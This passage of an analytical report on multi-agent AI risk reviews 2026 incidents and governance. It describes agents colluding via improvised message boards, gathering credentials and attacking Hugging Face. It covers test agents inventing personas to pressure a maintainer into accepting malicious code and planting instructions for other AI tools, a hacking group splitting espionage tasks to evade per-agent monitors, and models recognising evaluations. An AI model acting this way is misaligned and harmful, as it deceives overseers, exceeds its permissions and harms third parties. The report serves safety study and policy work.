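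OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of its multi-agent training, in which agents learn to delegate work and talk to one another. Agents that had no tools for this began to cooperate through whatever channels they could find, and did so more often as one training run went on. Dafoe and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that cooperative skills can also be harmful, and this looks like a real example. If OpenAI is right, developers may be able to reduce the problem by changing how they train each model, but they would have to preserve the ability to delegate, which customers pay for.

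### Traces left for later agents

AISI's incident came to light on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

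In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people, who looked to the project's maintainer like a real group, and used them to press him to accept the code, but he refused. A single agent could do the same anywhere, so Hammond and colleagues' scope rule would exclude the incident.

Collaboration between agents was a smaller part of the incident. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI was the only principal, and it was assessing the agents separately, so this too is a mild form of collusion. Anderson introduces the incident by saying that agents "coordinated while pressuring" the maintainer, but AISI lists the pressure and the collaboration as separate behaviours,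 and says that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

The traces matter for estimating how often this happens. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester would normally treat the 43 runs as independent trials. But if an agent in a later run picked up an account that an earlier one had left behind, the earlier run partly caused its behaviour. The 21% may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 starts such behaviour unprompted. It is also a poor guide to what a larger number of runs would produce, since each new trace could lead later agents to act out of bounds too.

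AISI's explanation is mostly about single agents. The task was hard, a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it can't yet say when the agents knew they were dealing with real people.

### A spying campaign in small pieces

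In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break the work into tasks that looked harmless, and other copies of Claude carried them out. All the agents shared a model and a principal, and they did what that principal wanted.

None of the three failure modes covers agents that cooperate as their principal wishes. The case belongs with attacks on safeguards, which Hammond and colleagues list under multi-agent security, and it resembles Jones and colleagues' experiment with two combined models.

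Whether interaction added anything depends on what we compare it with. A single agent that saw the whole plan might well have refused. But the hackers could have divided the work themselves and given each piece to a fresh copy of Claude that never dealt with another agent. Dividing the work hid its purpose, and the agents made dividing it quick and easy. For a company that watches for misuse, the problem is the same either way. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors fail against this kind of attack when they examine one agent at a time, which is how all current monitoring works as far as he knows.

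| | Hugging Face attack | AISI's tests | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI | AISI | A hacking group |
| Models | An internal research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run | Claude |
| Number of principals | One | One | One |
| Closest failure mode | Collusion | Collusion, in a minor part of the incident | None, since the agents obeyed their principal |
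| What the other agents added | Shared discoveries, many more attackers, and experiments that no lone agent could run | Ready-made accounts and materials | A division of the work that hid its purpose |

### Did anyone foresee this?

Anderson writes that all of this was anticipated. He cites the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which warned that groups of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member has, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which warned of rogue swarms and of attackers who split up forbidden tasks. Anderson's employer published the 2025 report, so he is not an independent judge of its predictions.

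The claim holds up well for GTG-1002. Hammond and colleagues described the method nine months before Anthropic's disclosure and had experimental evidence that it worked.

The case is weaker for Hugging Face. Hammond and colleagues' catalogue of three failure modes and seven risk factors fits most things that can go wrong between agents, so a match after the event is not very impressive. They also described the part of their report closest to this case, on groups that act as a collective, as speculative.

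Hubinger's argument about similar systems would lead us to expect an attack like this one, by hundreds of copies of one model. Drexler thinks collusion is fairly easy to prevent, and he suggested restricting communication and training each agent differently. OpenAI restricted communication, but the agents got round the restriction more than once. OpenAI had no reason to train each agent differently, so the incident counts against only part of Drexler's view.

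Anderson predicts that rogue swarms will have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a large goal needs more help and will look harder for it. Later incidents could test this. He calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed. The group spent days trying to cheat on a test, which isn't ambitious, but OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group's general use.

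If people did foresee these threats, the incidents may be better evidence that the research didn't reach the right readers than that there was too little of it. OpenAI's staff could have learned from existing papers that agents might collude through a shared system. The failure in June was the decision to let the test continue.

### Loyal agents with different owners

Dafoe and colleagues worried most about agents that serve their own principals well and still reach bad outcomes with one another. None of these cases fits that description. OpenAI's agents and AISI's acted against their single principal's wishes, and the Claude copies in the espionage campaign faithfully served one malicious principal.

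In AISI's account, the Mythos 5 agent planted instructions where it thought other people's AI tools might read and obey them. This is the closest the incidents come to an interaction between agents working for different principals, but it was an attack by a badly behaved agent, and aligning that agent better would have prevented it.

The missing cases may have occurred without anyone recording them. Security alarms revealed two of these incidents, and alarms respond to agents that break rules. When two haulage firms' agents each book more unloading slots than they need, no alarm goes off, and each firm's records show an agent doing its job. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. That list would also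 miss any harm in which every agent did what its user wanted, however common such harms were.

The best real example of that kind is still the German petrol stations, and economists found it by studying prices over several years. Anyone looking for similar harm among language-model agents would probably also have to study prices, queues and failed deals, since no one involved would have a reason to report it.

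### Are groups of agents still too rare to study?

Hammond and colleagues wrote that researchers had neglected groups of advanced agents partly because such groups were rare. That was a fair reason in February 2025, but it is hard to maintain now for agents under one owner. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once in a single set of experiments, and over a thousand of them formed a working group within days. Wijk and colleagues add that researchers told them OpenAI's models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and that other companies' agents have reportedly done so too. OpenAI describes such cases in training as rare, but a rare behaviour will appear often when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

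These incidents neither strengthen nor weaken the argument about agents that serve different principals. Researchers can learn little about how rival firms' agents bargain from watching copies of one model help each other cheat.

The incidents have also produced far more data than most experiments on groups of agents. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million message-board entries and some 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But the investigators could work with the data only at OpenAI's offices, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, and it let them publish only thirty passages of the agents' unedited reasoning.

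Groups of agents are therefore common in some places but still hard for outsiders to study. A university team with a grant could build its own swarm, but only from models that companies sell or publish, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was neither sold nor published. METR wants companies to give outside experts broad access after serious incidents, including letting them run the models involved and examine their training data. That would help answer a question METR's own investigators had to leave open, which is how many of those 700 agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had never interacted.

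## Whether companies and governments test and regulate groups of agents

Before releasing its agents, a company could estimate how much they influence one another by giving them the same tasks separately and then together. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers built and tested AI systems "in isolation", although those systems would soon interact. They recommended testing how well models cooperate, how other agents can exploit them, and whether groups acquire dangerous abilities that single agents lack.

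Their point about how companies build AI systems is out of date. OpenAI now trains agents to delegate work to one another, and Anderson expects companies to train agents together in more complex ways. He warns that if a company rewards each agent for its apparent contribution to a shared task, agents may learn to claim credit for others' work or hide their own methods. Testing an agent alone couldn't reveal these habits, because it would have no other agents to cheat.

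### Tests in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. On 26 August 2026, Anderson wrote that these cards contained only two kinds of multi-agent test. The card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what agents can do together, and some cards reported results from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition.

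His list was out of date eight days later, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a section on unwanted communication between agents, which draws on the Hugging Face attack. In one test, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks in ExploitGym and searched their reasoning for thoughts about other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of sampled runs. Astra considered it in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

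That is a large improvement, but 0.2% is not negligible at OpenAI's scale. If 10,000 agents worked on tasks this hard, about 20 would try to make contact, and a single agent's request for help started the July message board. An ordinary mix of tasks should produce fewer attempts, since agents mostly looked for help when they were stuck.

In a second test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task without internet access and left a simulated message board in its browser's stored files. Messages on the board urged the agent to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. The last two columns of the table count only runs in which the agent found the board.

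| Model | Found the board | Tried to communicate | Did what the messages asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 96% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 96% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | At least 96% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI repeated the test with dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and often delegate work to other agents. The dots never used the board. Their instructions restrict contact with agents outside their own system unless the user asks for it.

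Only one real agent takes part in each run of these tests. The messages on the board are fixed text, so no other agent can answer its doubts or press it to join in, as agents did in July. OpenAI's test measures whether a model obeys strangers' instructions, much like a test of whether it obeys instructions hidden on a web page. The test is useful because OpenAI can easily repeat it for every new model, but it can't show how a group of Astra agents would behave after a week of talking to one another.

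Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The same caution seems reasonable for a test that uses a message board full of suspicious requests.

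OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements covers agents that work for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, and communicate with one another without being asked to. It had already noticed this behaviour in internal testing.

### One agent at a time

OpenAI's largest alignment test of Astra replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' coding sessions. For each task, Astra continued the session alone while another model simulated its tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra searched for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, more often than its predecessor. This matters more in a group, because agents can share the credentials they find, as they did in July.

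The newer documents also focus on single models. The agentic safety tests in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cover malicious requests, hidden instructions and simulated influence campaigns, all of which concern the conduct of one model. The full card may include tests that the summary omits, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic ran no group tests. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google published a 217-page safety report for that model. The main findings thezvi picks out also concern a single model, such as its resistance to hidden instructions and its ability to tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public software registries, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but an agent could do this alone too.

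Outside testers don't necessarily test how AI systems interact. The security company Gray Swan compares leading models on 17 criteria in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias and interaction between people and AI among the tracker's subjects, but not interaction between AI systems.

System cards don't contain everything companies test, however. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe several other efforts:

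- Microsoft tested large networks of agents and found risks such as self-spreading attacks, amplified false information, and attacks that pass through agents without their noticing.
- Tencent released a tool that uses several agents to search for security flaws in connections between agents.
- Anthropic limits how many agents can run at once in one session of its Managed Agents product, and how far they can delegate work.

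Anthropic also ran the experiments on conflicting orders and pricing described earlier, so companies no longer test AI systems only in isolation. But the tests they publish for each new model still mostly cover single agents, so a customer comparing two system cards will learn little about how either model behaves in a group.

### Failures that happen together

Companies' overall judgements of risk can also depend on what happens when many agents share an environment. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, citing its Risk Report of August 2026. Anderson finds the company's assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates failures that affect many agents at once, such as when something in a shared code repository makes every agent that reads it misbehave.

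Suppose 1,000 agents work in such a repository, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sabotaging it on any given day. If the chances are independent, there is about a 10% chance each day that at least one agent does so, and almost no chance that a hundred do so on the same day. Now suppose instead that a file the agents all read sets off sabotage in all of them on one day in 10,000. Each agent's daily chance is still 1 in 10,000, so a tester who measured that rate on isolated agents could not tell the two cases apart. But a company could probably recover much more easily from one saboteur than from 1,000.

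Anderson therefore wants companies to monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in its main tests of whether monitoring can catch Astra's misbehaviour. Sol is a different model from Astra, but the two may share weaknesses because OpenAI trained both.

### What the law requires and what officials advise

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law that bears on groups of agents. Its Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This duty is narrow, since an agent that books unloading slots at a port, for example, would probably not count as high-risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed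 its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Under its third commitment, providers of the most capable models agree to keep assessing and reducing serious risks after release. This commitment is broad enough that it could cover multi-agent risks, but a provider could also meet much of it by testing single agents.

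Official advice is much more specific. Casper and Mindermann coordinated the Singapore Consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and describe it as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The sixth, multi-agent stability, is a group's ability to withstand failures that arise from interaction, such as feedback loops and errors that spread from agent to agent. It assigns work to three parties:

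1. Developers of agents should set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and work out how errors could spread or accumulate.
2. Organisations that use the agents should test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if each agent has already passed its own safety tests.
3. All parties should test across systems that share models, tools or infrastructure, and design controls for failures that happen together.

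This advice would address much of what Hammond and colleagues asked for in 2025, but the contributors acknowledge that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for some other principles. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, more research alone won't be enough, although this remark is about AI incidents in general, not multi-agent incidents specifically.

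Standards bodies in the US, Singapore and China have also begun to treat interactions between agents as a distinct risk. A Chinese standards committee lists among the risks false information that spreads between agents, conflicts that end in deadlock, and overloaded resources. Officials could turn such lists into binding rules, but most of this work so far is research reports, consultations and guidance.

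Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) analysed these risks for the Australian government in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They describe what organisations can do about each risk but deliberately make no policy recommendations, and the government says publishing the report doesn't commit it to any action. They also summarise the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. This second edition covers agents in much more detail than the first, and finds that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents create further risks.

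| Document | Legal force | What it asks for or finds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | Monitoring of high-risk systems, including their interactions where relevant |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties | Continuing assessment of serious risks from the most capable models |
| Singapore Consensus companion report | Scientific advice | Tests of how agents behave together |
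| Australian report by Reid and colleagues | Analysis for a government | A guide to who can control each risk |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Scientific assessment | A finding that interactions add to the risks from agents |

### Agents from different companies

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer's agents process its claims. Under federated governance, several organisations' agents meet on a platform with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs all the agents. An organisation is less able to prevent failures in a federated system than in one it controls, and less able still in an open environment.

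OpenAI ran the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, so it could in principle have tested them together beforehand. A haulage firm can't do this for the agents at a port because it doesn't know what instructions its rivals have given their agents, and its rivals have good reasons not to reveal them.

Even if everyone cooperated, the number of combinations of agents to test would grow quickly. Suppose ten companies each sell five kinds of agent. Those 50 kinds can form 1,225 different pairs and 19,600 different groups of three. When one company updates one agent, the tests of 49 pairs and 1,176 groups of three are out of date. Nobody could test every combination with every plausible set of instructions, so testers would have to choose the combinations that are most common or could do the most damage.

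A neutral tester can deal with part of this. Andon Labs already runs Claude models against other developers' models in Vending-Bench Arena, without needing those companies to work together. But Andon Labs writes the agents' instructions itself. A port that wanted to know how agents would behave on its docks would need haulage firms to submit the agents they actually use, perhaps to a testing service that kept each firm's instructions secret from the others.

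It is also hard to decide who is responsible for the result. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company lost control of AI systems, including the Hugging Face attack. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable, but the state knew whom to sue. But if two loyal agents from different firms block a port by each booking too many slots, both firms may have followed every rule, and each can truthfully say that the queue would have been shorter if the other had booked fewer.

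### The Paris memo

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, brought 40 experts together in Paris to discuss such problems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) sets out the five kinds of action that their memo proposes:

- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registers of models, so that people can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
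- Evaluate: build sandboxes, or closed test environments, in which agents meet other systems, and check for conflict, collusion and manipulation.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain dangerous behaviour automatically, because people may react too slowly.
- Report: collect incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

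Shared sandboxes address the testing problem most directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends that sandbox tests assess several interacting agents. Agent IDs would make it easier to find out whose agents caused a failure, and liability rules could then determine who pays. But IDs wouldn't settle how to divide the blame between, for example, two haulage firms whose agents both followed their instructions.

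The memo's full title mentions thresholds for governing multi-agent AI, though the foundation's announcement gives no figures. Setting them would be difficult because limits on each company don't limit the group. Suppose a port has 100 slots a day and investigates any firm that books more than 15. If ten firms each try to book 14, they request 140 slots in total, but none of them is investigated. A limit on total bookings or last-minute cancellations would catch the problem, but only the port can see all the bookings. For the same reason, stock exchanges, rather than individual traders, halt trading when prices fall too fast.

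The companion report to the Singapore Consensus assigns a similar role to whoever controls the environment where agents run, who should be able to stop the agents and reverse their effects. That works for a port or a marketplace, but nobody controls the open internet, so the remaining options there depend on cooperation between governments. Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests maritime law as a model because that law obliges countries to cooperate in waters that none of them owns. The article proposes the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a starting point, along with registers of models and a central system for reporting incidents.

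None of these proposals is binding yet, and it is still undecided who should do what. The Cooperative AI Foundation planned a seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*, to discuss who is best placed to carry out each of the five actions.
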